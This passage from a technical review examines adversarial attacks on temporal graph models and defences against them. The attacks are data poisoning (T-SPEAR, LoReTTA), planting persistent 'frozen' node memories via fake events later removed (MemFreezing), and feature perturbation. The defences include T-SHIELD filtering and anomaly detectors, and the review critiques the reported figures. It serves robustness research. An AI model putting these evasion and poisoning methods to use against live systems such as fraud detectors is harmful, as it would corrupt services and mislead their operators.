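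$$\mathcal L_{\text{tmp}} = -\sum_{(u,v,t)}\ \sum_{i\in\{u,v\}} e^{-\theta (t - t_i^-)}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(h_i(t), h_i(t_i^-)\big)$$

The sum runs over the events that the filter keeps, $h_i(t)$ is the embedding of node $i$ at time $t$, $t_i^-$ is the time of its previous event, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The exponential weakens the penalty after a long gap, when a real change is more likely. With $\theta = 0.01$ and times in seconds, as in these data sets, the weight falls to 0.05 after five minutes and to 0.002 after ten. Unless the code rescales time, the penalty has little effect on nodes whose events are more than a few minutes apart.

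The results suggest that the penalty has little effect. The table gives TGN's MRR at $p = 0.3$ under T-SPEAR, and the last column gives the AUC for distinguishing real events from false ones.

| Data | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Filter only | Filter and penalty | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5% | 60.0% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.86 |
| MOOC | 61.8% | 48.2% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 0.67 |
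| UCI | 44.2% | 41.6% | 44.7% | 45.4% | 0.62 |

Averaged over these three data sets and three attack sizes, T-SHIELD raised MRR by 11.2% relative to the undefended model, and the filter alone raised it by 11.0%. Adding the penalty made the result slightly worse in three of the nine cases. The 11.2% is an average, although the paper's abstract presents it as the largest gain. The largest gain was 27%, on Wikipedia at $p = 0.3$, where T-SHIELD recovered almost four fifths of the lost performance. It recovered about two fifths on MOOC, where the filter was much worse at recognising false events.

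The UCI results are harder to interpret because the defended model did better on poisoned data than the undefended model did on clean data, which removing false events cannot explain. A defence adapted from static graphs did even better on UCI, with an MRR of 46.5%. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to approximate the network by its main patterns, and gives more weight in training to links that fit them. Both defences may have improved the scores by making training on this small data set more stable.

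Lee and colleagues also tested a filter that removes events between nodes with dissimilar embeddings. The filter lowered performance under T-SPEAR by 1.0% on average. It makes little sense on Wikipedia and MOOC, where every event connects a person to a page or course item, because the two need not have similar embeddings.

T-SPEAR is an unusually favourable test for T-SHIELD, because the attack inserts the events that a TGN scores lowest and T-SHIELD deletes events by the same criterion. When events were added at random, T-SHIELD's average gain was only 5.3%, partly because there was less damage to repair. Lee and colleagues also tuned T-SHIELD's thresholds on the two attacks used in the final tests, so a defender facing an unknown attack might choose worse ones.

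### The cost of removing surprising links

A filter of this kind cannot distinguish a false event from a real one that the model rates as unlikely, such as the first message between two people. *Exploring the Performance of Continuous-Time Dynamic Link Prediction Algorithms* (Romero, Buyl and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model will rate a link as more likely if the same pair has already interacted in the training data. First contacts are therefore the real events most at risk of being filtered out.

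The share of events that are first contacts varies widely between data sets. It is 2.5% in the Enron emails, 12% in Wikipedia, 34% in UCI and 43% in MOOC, calculated from the counts of events and distinct pairs in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022). *Base3* (2025) lists the share of test links that do not occur in the training data as 0.11 for Wikipedia and 0.99 for a large set of reviews.

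Suppose, using invented error rates, that a filter catches 80% of false events but also removes half of all first contacts and 5% of repeated ones. In a stream with 1,000 real events and 300 false ones, it removes 240 false events. It also removes about 100 real events if first contacts are as common as in Wikipedia, and about 240 if they are as common as in MOOC. The same filter can therefore be useful on one network and harmful on another.

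The lost events are also disproportionately new contacts, so the model has less opportunity to learn how such contacts arise. It may then give them even lower scores, and as the threshold rises, the filter removes still more of them. This could be a serious problem for a bank, where a first payment to an unfamiliar account may be the most important event.

The best threshold on the Bitcoin ratings rose only from 0 to 0.1, which is close to no filter. People seldom rate the same trader twice, so a stricter filter would probably have discarded much of the real data. The average gain on this dataset was 1.9%.

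Lee and colleagues do not compare T-SHIELD with an undefended model when both are trained on clean data, which would be the most direct test, but their Wikipedia results provide a hint. As the attack grew from 10% to 30% of the real events, T-SHIELD's MRR fell only from 77.1% to 76.1% under T-SPEAR and from 77.3% to 76.5% under random additions. If this nearly flat trend continues down to zero, T-SHIELD would score about 77% on clean data, against 80.5% for the undefended model. The filter itself would then lower MRR by about three points even without an attack.

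The tuning procedure may have made this drawback worse. Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds by MRR on the validation period, but for models with a filter they counted only the events that the filter kept. A strict filter can raise such a score just by discarding events that the model predicts badly. The final test avoids this problem because it includes every real event.

### LoReTTA: deleting important events

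In *LoReTTA*, Himanshu Pal, Venkata Sai Pranav Bachina and colleagues object that T-SPEAR needs a computationally demanding surrogate model and access to data from the validation and test periods. Their attack uses only the training data. It deletes important events and then inserts false ones in their place.

LoReTTA chooses which events to delete using one of 16 measures. Four, such as the number of neighbours of the two endpoints, come from static graphs and score each event in the network as it stood at that time. One is random choice. The other 11 build on temporal PageRank, which rates a node by the paths that lead to it. Each path must follow events in the order they happened, and counts for less if many other events intervened along the way.

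Nine of those 11 measures look for moments when the ranking of nodes changes sharply. If $r^{(t_i)}$ is the vector of all nodes' temporal PageRank at time $t_i$, the change is

$$\delta^{(t_i)} = d\big(r^{(t_i)}, r^{(t_{i-1})}\big).$$

The distance $d$ may be, for example, one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, or the share of the most important nodes that has been replaced. LoReTTA deletes the events at the times with the largest $\delta$ until it has used its budget.

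It then inserts one false event for each deletion. The times again follow the real distribution, and the two endpoints must both have been active recently but never have interacted with each other. The attack also tracks how many events each node has lost and gained, so that the totals stay nearly the same. For example, a user who loses three real contacts receives three false ones, so a detector that only counts each user's contacts would not detect the change.

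This takes much less computation than T-SPEAR. On the same hardware, LoReTTA needed about six minutes on Wikipedia and T-SPEAR needed 72. LoReTTA was two to five times as fast on the other three data sets.

The size of the budget is unclear, however. The paper defines it as the total number of deletions and insertions, but the procedure uses the whole budget for deletions and then makes the same number of insertions. If the experiments followed the procedure, a 30% budget meant changes equal to 60% of the training events, twice as many as T-SPEAR made.

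### What LoReTTA's losses mean

Pal and colleagues attacked the same four models on Wikipedia, MOOC, UCI and Enron, except that TGAT and DySAT ran out of memory on MOOC. Their abstract gives the largest loss for each data set as 15.6% on Enron, 28.8% on UCI, 31.5% on Wikipedia and 42.0% on MOOC. All four figures match the full results for TGN, but the Wikipedia figure is a relative drop in MRR, while the others are drops in percentage points. The table puts the losses on one scale, using the most damaging of the paper's five main versions of LoReTTA.

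| Data | Loss in the abstract | Clean MRR | Random additions | T-SPEAR | LoReTTA | LoReTTA's relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOC | 42.0% | 61.8% | 31.9% | 32.1% | 19.8% | 68% |
| Wikipedia | 31.5% | 80.5% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 54.1% | 33% |
| UCI | 28.8% | 44.2% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 15.4% | 65% |
| Enron | 15.6% | 27.9% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 12.3% | 56% |

The abstract also reports an average loss of 29.47% across four data sets and four models. That number is exactly the mean of the four unrounded figures for TGN, so it leaves out the other three models.

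T-SPEAR did no better than random additions against TGN in these experiments. Pal and colleagues restricted every attack here to the training data, whereas Lee and colleagues had also put false events into the validation and test periods. T-SPEAR's original advantage may therefore have come largely from false events that the model processed while making predictions. If so, choosing unlikely pairs of nodes is more useful for corrupting a model's input or memory than its training.

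LoReTTA's choice of which events to delete matters more on some networks than on others. On Enron, deleting events at random and replacing them left TGN at 27.5%, practically unharmed, while deleting events between well-connected people lowered it to 12.3%. On Wikipedia, random deletion did more damage than deletion guided by three of the five main importance measures. The best measure changes from one data set to the next, so an attacker who cannot test the victim model would not know which to use.

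Wikipedia is also an exception in that deleting events without replacing them harmed TGN and DySAT more than LoReTTA did. Pal and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that Wikipedia editors work in separate subject areas and that false events between areas help the model to generalise, which offsets some of the damage. One version of LoReTTA raised TGAT's MRR on Wikipedia from 57.0% to 61.5%.

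Pal and colleagues also varied how much of the training data the attacker could see. Every version of the attack they tested did at least as much damage to TGN on Wikipedia with 20% of the data as with 80%, so a partial leak could be enough for an attack.

DySAT was robust to T-SPEAR, but on UCI the main versions of LoReTTA reduced its MRR by 67% to 73%, more than any other victim model's. TGAT's MRR fell the least on Wikipedia and UCI, although its clean score on UCI was only 16.3%, which left less room for a drop. On Enron, the version of LoReTTA that targets well-connected people reduced MRR by 56% to 58% for all four models.

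The exact sizes of all these drops may be inaccurate. The two papers share ten combinations of model and data set, and they report identical clean scores and standard deviations for all ten. Pal and colleagues therefore probably took these scores from the earlier paper instead of measuring them again, but their set-up may have been different. Random additions lowered TGN's MRR on MOOC to 55.4% in the earlier experiments and to 31.9% in the later ones, even though the attacker altered less of the data in the later ones. If the later set-up produces lower scores even without an attack, the reported drops are too large.

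On Enron, oddly, deleting events without replacing them raised the MRR of every victim model far above its clean score. TGN's rose from 27.9% to between 41% and 54%. Pal and colleagues count these as failed attacks, which increases the number of comparisons LoReTTA wins against its baselines. But such a large improvement after losing 30% of the training data suggests that the clean and attacked scores are not comparable. The comparison with T-SPEAR and random additions is more reliable, because Pal and colleagues ran those attacks themselves.

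### Four anomaly detectors

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Pal and colleagues tested their attack against detectors built for event streams: MIDAS, F-FADE and two versions of AnoEdge. They measured each detector's precision and recall in finding the false events. No detector exceeded 0.7 on both measures, and Pal and colleagues conclude that LoReTTA is practically undetectable.

That claim is too strong, because on Wikipedia F-FADE had a precision of 1.00, so essentially everything it flagged was false. Its recall was only 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the version of LoReTTA. A defender could still delete the flagged events and lose almost no real ones, and so many correct alarms would also reveal the attack.

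Detectors found some of LoReTTA's false events, but none worked well in every case. On UCI, one AnoEdge detector found 84% of the false events from one version of LoReTTA with a precision of 0.65. About 30% of the events in the poisoned data are false, so flagging events at random would give a precision of about 0.30. F-FADE's precision on UCI was 0.98 for two versions of LoReTTA and about 0.3 for the other three.

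### Why T-SHIELD failed against LoReTTA

Pal and colleagues also trained TGN on the poisoned data with four defences: SVD, the cosine filter, T-SHIELD, and T-SHIELD without the smoothness penalty. The table gives the MRR for two versions of LoReTTA, one that deletes events between well-connected nodes and one that deletes events from times when the ranking of nodes changed direction most. T-SHIELD without the penalty gave nearly the same results as the full method.

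| Data | Version of LoReTTA | No defence | SVD | Cosine filter | T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Well-connected nodes | 66.2% | 41.0% | 27.6% | 10.3% |
| Wikipedia | Ranking change | 54.1% | 46.0% | 17.9% | 9.6% |
| UCI | Well-connected nodes | 17.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| UCI | Ranking change | 15.4% | 34.3% | 7.6% | 6.1% |

SVD roughly doubled the score on UCI, so LoReTTA does not defeat all four defences on both data sets. T-SHIELD made the scores much worse. A model that ranks the true link at random among 100 false ones has an expected MRR of about 5%, so TGN with T-SHIELD was barely better than guessing on UCI and not much better on Wikipedia.

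Pal and colleagues explain this by the filter's deletion of mostly real events. Only 29% to 42% of the events that T-SHIELD deleted were false, when false events made up about 30% of the data, so the model's scores evidently contained little information about which events were false.

But poor selection alone doesn't explain such a collapse. Deleting 30% of the training events at random, without any false insertions, left TGN with an MRR of 21.8% on UCI. T-SHIELD must have deleted far more than that or disrupted training in some other way. There may be a feedback loop in which LoReTTA lowers the scores of real events, the filter removes those that fall below its threshold, and the model has less to learn from, which lowers the scores further. *LoReTTA* reports what proportion of the deleted events were false, but not how many events the filter deleted.

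The experiment also lacks a control, because Pal and colleagues do not report how T-SHIELD performed on clean data or against T-SPEAR in their own set-up. If T-SHIELD had kept TGN near 76% on Wikipedia under T-SPEAR, as in the earlier paper, the collapse would clearly be due to LoReTTA. Without that result, unsuitable thresholds or a difference in the code could also have caused it.

Still, a plausibility filter will probably do badly against this kind of attack. The filter detects false events only by their low scores. T-SPEAR practically guarantees low scores, but LoReTTA chooses its events without using a model and spreads them over recently active nodes in natural proportions. Many of these events may score no lower than a real first contact, so a threshold strict enough to remove them would remove real first contacts too. The filter also cannot restore the events that LoReTTA deleted.

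LoReTTA's false events match the stream in timing and activity, but the attack does not select them for high scores from T-SHIELD. When it can choose among several times for a pair of nodes, it even picks a distant one, because the pair is less likely to interact then. An adaptive attack on T-SHIELD would estimate these scores with a surrogate model and insert only events that it expects to pass the threshold.

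Such an attacker would pay a price, which follows from the training loss. For an event in the training data, the loss is $-\log \hat y$. If $\hat y = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the classifier's output before the logistic function $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log \hat y)}{\partial z} = -(1-\hat y).$$

A false event pushes $z$ upwards with a strength of 0.95 if its score is 0.05, but only 0.1 if its score is 0.9. An attacker who has to keep scores above a threshold of 0.9 would therefore need more than nine times as many events for the same direct effect on training, so the filter could limit the damage even if it removes no false events.

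The limit covers only this direct effect. A plausible false event also enters the memory of both nodes and their lists of recent neighbours, and its influence there need not shrink as its score rises. An adaptive attacker could look for events that pass the filter but change the stored state as much as possible. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Pal and colleagues tested such an attack.

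## Attacking stored node memory: MemFreezing

T-SPEAR and LoReTTA corrupt the data a model learns from. But on a live platform, the model is already trained, and genuine events keep arriving after the attack. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees every node and event up to the moment of the attack but nothing afterwards. Later events can dilute the attacker's changes and involve new nodes the attacker could not target. Dai and colleagues call theirs the first attack under this restriction, although the online version of TD-PGD also lacks future knowledge. MemFreezing is new in trying to make the damage last by exploiting node memory.

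### How a false event fades

TGN usually updates a node's memory with a GRU, which mixes the old memory with new content:

$$s_{\text{new}} = z \odot s_{\text{old}} + (1-z)\odot n$$

The candidate $n$ depends on the old memory and the message from the latest event. The gate $z$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the update keeps.

Suppose a memory is one number, the gate is always 0.6, and every genuine event produces a candidate of 0.7. After one genuine event, a memory of 0.20 becomes 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. If the attacker then inserts a false event with a candidate of −1, the memory falls to −0.16.

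| Stage | No attack | Ordinary false event | Frozen memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one genuine event | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the false event | – | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| After one more genuine event | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| After three more | 0.64 | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| After five more | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.16 |

Each genuine event shrinks the ordinary disturbance to 60% of its previous size, so only 8% is left after five events. In the last column, later events produce a candidate of −0.16 instead of 0.7, so each update leaves the memory at the same value. The error grows from 0.56 to 0.84 because the memory should have kept changing.

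An attacker could try to freeze a node's memory by pushing the gate close to 1, so that the node ignores its messages. Dai and colleagues tried this on 100 nodes in a TGN trained on Wikipedia, but later events still changed the memories. The best gate values they found for this model averaged 0.64, and they estimate a theoretical ceiling of about 0.88. Even at 0.88, only 15% of a disturbance would remain after 15 updates.

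A node's memory can also freeze while the gate is below 1. The memory stays the same when $(1-z)\odot(n - s_{\text{old}}) = 0$, so wherever the gate $z$ is below 1, the candidate $n$ must equal the stored value. Messages depend partly on the memories of a node's neighbours, so an attacker can try to meet this condition by giving neighbours similar memories. Dai and colleagues call this cross-freezing. When they gave a node and two of its neighbours the same memory, the memories soon became nearly constant and stayed that way.

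MemFreezing's theoretical explanation is that similar neighbours raise the gate's upper limit to about 0.96. That can't be the full explanation, because at 0.96 a disturbance would still lose almost half its size in 15 updates. The messages must also produce candidates close to the stored memory.

The strength of this lock may depend on how the model updates memory. Dai and colleagues describe the update as combining messages from a node's neighbours. In the TGN of Rossi and colleagues, however, a node receives messages only from new events that involve it, so a frozen neighbour reinforces the lock only when the two interact again. Repeat interactions are common on Wikipedia but would be rarer in a network where many interactions are between nodes that have not interacted before.

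### Finding a stable state and planting it

The attacker knows the model's parameters, the graph so far and the current node memories. They can add nodes and events but cannot change genuine ones. In the main experiments they can target 5% of the nodes, or about 460 on Wikipedia. A third of these are root nodes, the best-connected nodes in the graph. The rest are support nodes, the two best-connected neighbours of each root.

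For each target, the attacker simulates repeated memory updates among the root and its supports until the cosine similarity between the memory before and after an update exceeds 0.9. The resulting memory is the node's ideal frozen state, $s^*$.

The attack relies on the fact that node memories carry little information when they are all alike and never change, so its search does not refer to wrong predictions. In a preliminary test, Dai and colleagues held every node memory in TGN and JODIE at zero and reported that accuracy fell by more than 30%.

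The attacker then adjusts the target memories by gradient descent to reduce the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal L_u^{\text{freeze}} = \sum_{k \in \text{supp}(u)} \Big[\mathrm{MSE}(s_k^*, s_k^+) + \mathrm{MSE}(s_u^+, s_k^+)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal L_u^{\text{prop}} = \sum_{k \in \text{aug}(u)} \mathrm{MSE}\big(s_u,\ \mathrm{mem}(m_{uk}, s_k)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors, and $s^+$ is a memory after its next update. The first loss keeps the supports near their frozen states and close to the target $u$. The second pushes the memory of a neighbour $k$ towards that of $u$ after $k$ receives a message from $u$, so that the target's state spreads.

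The set $\text{aug}(u)$ includes stand-ins for future neighbours, which the attacker cannot yet see. Some are copies of up to ten recent neighbours with random noise added to their memories. Others have all-zero memories, like new nodes, and their number depends on how many recent neighbours were new. This method assumes that a node's future neighbours will resemble its past ones, which is plausible on Wikipedia, where the memories of neighbouring nodes have an average cosine similarity of 0.87. When Dai and colleagues connected the targets to nodes with random memories instead, the frozen state still spread, though less strongly.

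Finally, the attacker creates one fake node and one false event for each target, choosing the event's content so that the model's update produces the desired memory. The attacker then removes the fake nodes and events, but the altered memories remain. A defender who later inspects the graph would find nothing unusual. On Wikipedia, the attack takes about 460 false events, a hundredth of the number T-SPEAR adds at its usual budget.

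Choosing the content of the false messages may be harder in practice than in these experiments. The content of a Wikipedia event is a vector of 172 numbers computed from text. A real attacker would have to write an edit that produces the right numbers, whereas Dai and colleagues optimise the numbers directly. They show that the means and standard deviations of the false messages stay within the range of genuine ones, which is a weak test of whether the messages look real.

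### Does the frozen state last and spread?

In TGN on Wikipedia, the cosine similarity between the targets' memories and their state at the time of the attack stayed above 0.92 for more than ten time steps. The similarity of their direct neighbours' memories to that state rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.88 after 15, and for nodes two links away it rose from 0.24 to 0.84.

Neighbours on this network have a similarity of roughly 0.88 even without the attack, but here they reached it in an unusual way. The attack moved the targets away from their neighbours, and the neighbours then moved towards the targets, which stayed almost where they were.

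How long the attack lasts depends on both parts of the freezing loss. Without the term for ideal frozen states, the targets' memories drifted away from the planted values, and without the whole loss they drifted faster. When Dai and colleagues added a term that rewards wrong predictions, the attack did more damage in the first batch of events, but the memories recovered sooner. An attacker may therefore have to choose between immediate and lasting damage.

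### Link prediction

The experiments use data on Wikipedia edits, Reddit posts and links between Reddit communities. The victim models are TGN, JODIE, DyRep (another event-stream model with node memory) and ROLAND, a snapshot model that also stores a state for each node. Dai and colleagues compared MemFreezing with three attacks from work on static graphs (FakeNode, TDGIA and a heuristic version of Meta-Attack), but not with T-SPEAR, TD-PGD or any other attack on temporal models.

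The MemFreezing paper reports accumulated accuracy, the share of correct predictions since the attack. The table compares MemFreezing with TDGIA when each targets 5% of nodes. TDGIA is usually the strongest rival at the moment of attack.

| Network | Model | Clean | TDGIA, at attack → 50 steps later | MemFreezing, at attack → 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | TGN | 0.93 | 0.77 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.75 |
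| Wikipedia | JODIE | 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Wikipedia | DyRep | 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.75 |
| Wikipedia | ROLAND | 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.93 | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| Reddit posts | TGN | 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Reddit posts | JODIE | 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Reddit posts | DyRep | 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.91 |
| Reddit posts | ROLAND | 0.95 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.82 → 0.80 |
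| Reddit links | TGN | 0.90 | 0.72 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.77 |
| Reddit links | JODIE | 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.82 |
| Reddit links | DyRep | 0.90 | 0.74 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Reddit links | ROLAND | 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.77 |

TDGIA did more immediate damage than MemFreezing in every row, but 50 steps later it had almost no effect on the accumulated score. MemFreezing lowered accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points after 50 steps, and the accumulated score was lower by then than at the start in ten of the 12 rows. The exceptions were TGN and JODIE on Reddit posts.

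When accuracy is falling, the accumulated score understates the later damage. TGN on Wikipedia scored 0.80 after 25 steps and 0.75 after 50. If each step has the same number of predictions, its accuracy over the last 25 of those steps was about 0.70. The same averaging quickly hides a brief drop, so the scores cannot show exactly how soon the victim models recovered from TDGIA.

A smaller attack that targeted 1% of nodes also worked, leaving TGN's accuracy after 50 steps at 0.85 on Wikipedia and 0.83 on Reddit posts. On a network of messages between 1.1 million Wikipedia users, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.91 with 1% of nodes targeted and to 0.84 with 5%. But 1% of that network is more than 11,000 nodes, and each needs its own fake account.

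The paper's tables give no standard deviations, so differences of a point or two mean little. The paper also reports results for a fourth network, of links in Reddit post titles, but at the 5% budget all 48 scores under attack are identical to those for the other network of Reddit links. This is probably a copying error, so the table above leaves out the fourth network's results.

### Node classification

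Dai and colleagues also tested whether the models could still identify banned Wikipedia users. When the attack targeted 5% of nodes, the accumulated AUC after 50 steps fell from 0.90 to 0.80 for TGN, from 0.89 to 0.77 for DyRep and from 0.90 to 0.77 for ROLAND. JODIE's fell only from 0.88 to 0.85, and with 1% of nodes targeted it was back at 0.88.

The MemFreezing paper attributes JODIE's resistance to its use of the time since a node's last event. The attack cannot easily distort that interval, which may itself be informative. In the paper's example, a user who returns after a long absence is less likely to be banned.

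JODIE shows no such advantage in link prediction. Averaged over the three networks, it lost about ten points, the same as DyRep, and on Reddit posts it lost 14 points while DyRep lost five. Elapsed time may help predict who gets banned but be less useful for predicting who will interact with whom.

### An attacker without the victim's parameters

In a black-box test, Dai and colleagues used surrogate models trained on part of the victim's training data to plan the attack. After 50 steps, TGN's accuracy on Wikipedia was 0.84 with a surrogate trained on 80% of the data and 0.87 with one trained on 60%, compared with 0.75 under the white-box attack. Using surrogates thus removed half to two thirds of the attack's effect.

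These surrogates may be unrealistically similar to the victim. After 20 rounds of training, their parameters had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.96 with the victim's, and the similarity had been falling since training began. This suggests that the surrogates and the victim started from the same random weights, which an outsider would not know. In a further test, false messages optimised for three models at once also lowered accuracy, but less than the white-box attack did.

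### Defences

Adversarial training, which exposes the model to disturbed memories while it learns, lowered TGN's clean accuracy on Wikipedia from 93% to 90%. A penalty on how strongly the output responds to small input changes lowered it to 88%. With either defence, MemFreezing still reduced accuracy by about ten points after 50 steps.

A third defence, adapted from GNNGuard, discards the half of a node's neighbours whose memories are least similar to its own. It made almost no difference. After 50 steps, TGN's accuracy on Wikipedia was 0.76 with the filter and 0.75 without it. The attack makes connected nodes more alike, so a filter that keeps the most similar neighbours is poorly suited to stopping it. T-SHIELD's smoothness penalty might have the same problem, because it rewards embeddings that hardly change.

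Resetting memories, either at random or every 25 steps, gave little protection. It also risked lowering accuracy on clean data, because a reset erases a node's genuine history along with any planted state. Detecting the attack by looking for memories that have stopped changing is unreliable too, because more than 70% of memory updates in TGN on Wikipedia are naturally small.

A defender could instead try to trace a suspicious prediction back to the events that influenced it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, developed a method that estimates how much each past event contributed to a TGN's prediction, tracing its influence through earlier memory updates as well as through the node's neighbours. Its explanations matched the model's predictions better than those of four older methods, which treat the memory as fixed and would therefore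 miss an event that affects the prediction only through memory. But Liu and colleagues did not test the method on attacked models, and they traced memories back through at most ten levels of updates, so it could miss an older false event.

Replacing TGN's GRU with an LSTM weakened the attack somewhat, because the attacker then has to freeze both the long-term and the short-term state. The similarity between the targets' planted memories and those of their neighbours reached only about 0.6, and accuracy fell by an average of 8% after 100 steps. Dai and colleagues also suggest, but did not build, a defence that relies less on memory and more on current input when the memory looks suspicious.

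### Is memory itself the weakness?

Dai and colleagues designed the attack to target memory, and all four of their victim models store a state for each node. They tested no model without one, such as TGAT or DySAT, so their results cannot show that memory makes a model more vulnerable overall.

The architecture does support the narrower conclusion that, at least after training, only models with memory risk damage that persists after the attacker removes a false event. The event's effects can remain in TGN's memory but not in TGAT, which has no memory.

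Models without memory have other weaknesses. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, poisoning harmed TGAT, which has no memory, about as much as TGN, which does. Memory also doesn't preserve every disturbance. Damage lasts only if the attack creates a state that later updates keep reproducing, and FakeNode's effect on the same four models largely disappeared even though its fake nodes stayed in the graph.

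How much a model relies on its memory also matters, but the link prediction results are hard to interpret. TGN lost 16 points on average and DyRep lost ten, even though DyRep uses a node's memory directly as its embedding, while TGN combines it with the memories of neighbours. TGN may have lost more because several frozen memories enter each prediction, but the two models also differ in other ways.

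A cleaner comparison would use the version of TGN that Rossi and colleagues built without memory but otherwise identical. Its precision on unaltered Wikipedia data was nearly 4% lower than that of the version with memory. That is a much smaller loss than the 30% or more that followed when Dai and colleagues disabled memory in trained models, although the two papers use different measures. A model trained without memory apparently learns to get much of the same information from recent neighbours. Running the same false events against both versions, first with the events left in the graph and then with them removed, would show how much of the damage is due to memory.

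## Changing node features: optimised perturbations and injected nodes

MemFreezing alters a node's memory through the content of a false event. A feature attack is more direct because it changes the attribute vectors in $X_t$ that the model takes as input. Few researchers have tested such attacks on temporal graph models, and the clearest experiment concerns node classification, not link prediction.

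### An easier search with a shorter reach

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a study of static graphs, defines a feature attack as an addition, $X \mapsto X + \Delta X$. Binary features leave the attacker with the same kind of search over combinations as edges do, but with continuous features the attacker can follow the gradient. For a small change,

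$$\mathcal L(X+\Delta X) \approx \mathcal L(X) + \sum_{v,k} \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial X_{vk}}\, \Delta X_{vk},$$

where $X_{vk}$ is the $k$-th feature of node $v$. Unlike an edge attack, which has to jump between 0 and 1, a feature attack can take a small step, recompute the gradient and continue. It also needs no rounding at the end, since fractional values are valid features. Finding the worst possible change is still hard, because the network's response is not linear.

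However, a feature change spreads less freely than an edge change. The first layer of a GCN computes $\hat A X W$, so a feature attack adds $\hat A\, \Delta X\, W$ and leaves $\hat A$ unchanged. A change to one node's vector therefore reaches other nodes only through existing edges, one hop per layer. A new edge can connect two distant parts of the graph, but it can only bring in a vector that some node already has, whereas a feature attack can create a vector unlike any in the data.

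Attackers may also find node features harder to change than edges. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, where a criminal can fake transactions but can't easily change a customer's recorded age.

### The DBLP-5 experiment

Sharma and colleagues tested a feature attack on DBLP-5, a co-author network with 6,600 authors, ten snapshots and 100 features per author. The features come from word2vec, a method that represents words as vectors, applied to each author's papers. The models had to identify which of five research fields an author belongs to. The attack applies the TDAP rule to features, so the natural change in them sets the limit:

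$$\lVert X'_t - X_t \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon\, \lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

The search is TD-PGD without the rounding step. The table gives the approximate largest drops in accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Edge changes, well-connected authors | Edge changes, random authors | Feature changes, random authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DySAT | 0.69 | 5% | under 5% | 30% |
| EvolveGCN | 0.68 | 30% | under 5% | 30% |
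| GC-LSTM | 0.69 | well over half | 20% | 30% |

A 30% drop leaves an accuracy of about 0.48. Sharma and colleagues write that edge changes could not cause even a 5% drop for random authors. This is true of DySAT and EvolveGCN but not of GC-LSTM.

The three models differ greatly under edge changes but hardly at all under feature changes, so DySAT's apparent robustness on this network is specific to edge attacks. This may be because all three models take the same word vectors as input and the attacker can alter those vectors in every snapshot, which leaves attention over time with no clean history to draw on.

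The size of the drop is less certain than it looks, because the description of the attack leaves two points open. One is how the attack enforces the limit. In the edge version, the projection clips every value to between 0 and 1, which makes sense for flips but would prevent the attacker from lowering a feature. The correct projection for this budget shrinks every proposed change $s$ towards zero by the same amount $\mu$, whatever its sign:

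$$s \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(s)\,\max(|s| - \mu,\, 0)$$

Suppose the proposed feature changes are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.2, and their absolute values can sum to at most 1. The correct projection gives 0.6, −0.4 and 0. The projection designed for edges gives 0.85, 0 and 0.15, which loses the useful reduction in the second feature. Sharma and colleagues don't give a new projection for features. If they kept the edge projection, an attack using the correct one could do more damage.

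It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each author or to the whole matrix. If it covers all 6,600 authors together and the attacker can use all of it on one, even a small $\varepsilon$ would allow a very large change to that author's vector. The 30% drop would then be weak evidence about the effect of subtle attacks.

### Why few links might favour a feature attack

Sharma and colleagues suggest that feature changes succeed on random authors because these authors have few co-authors, so the rule allows few edge flips, and because the words in someone's papers are closely tied to their field.

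The first explanation depends largely on the fact that the attacker can only make a whole number of flips. The random targets have about ten links over the ten snapshots, or one per snapshot. If an author's only link disappears and a new one replaces it, that makes two natural changes. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 0.2 flips, so the attacker can make none, and even $\varepsilon = 0.5$ allows only one. A feature budget has no such threshold, because the attacker can use any fraction of it.

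The GCN equation gives another reason. In $\hat A$, the weight on a node's own vector is $1/(d+1)$ if the node has $d$ links, which is 0.5 for an author with one link and about 0.05 for an author with 20. Changing an author's own features therefore has a much stronger direct effect when the author has few links. But each edge flip also has a stronger effect at such a node, because a single new neighbour makes up a large part of the average, so edge changes might have done well too without the limit on flips.

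The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Sharma and colleagues report feature attacks only for random authors. Running the same attack on well-connected authors would show whether the number of links matters. The close tie between words and fields would still be specific to this task. Whether two people will write a paper together may depend more on their past collaboration.

Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, attacked models that predict speeds on a road network from real sensor readings. The attacker controls only a few sensors and tries to make one route look congested. The attack increased the error on the targeted roads several-fold but barely changed the error across the whole network. Training on attacked examples gave limited protection. Zhang attributes this to each sensor's forecast depending on its own reading.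 This dependence is stronger than in link prediction because the input feature and the predicted quantity are both speed.

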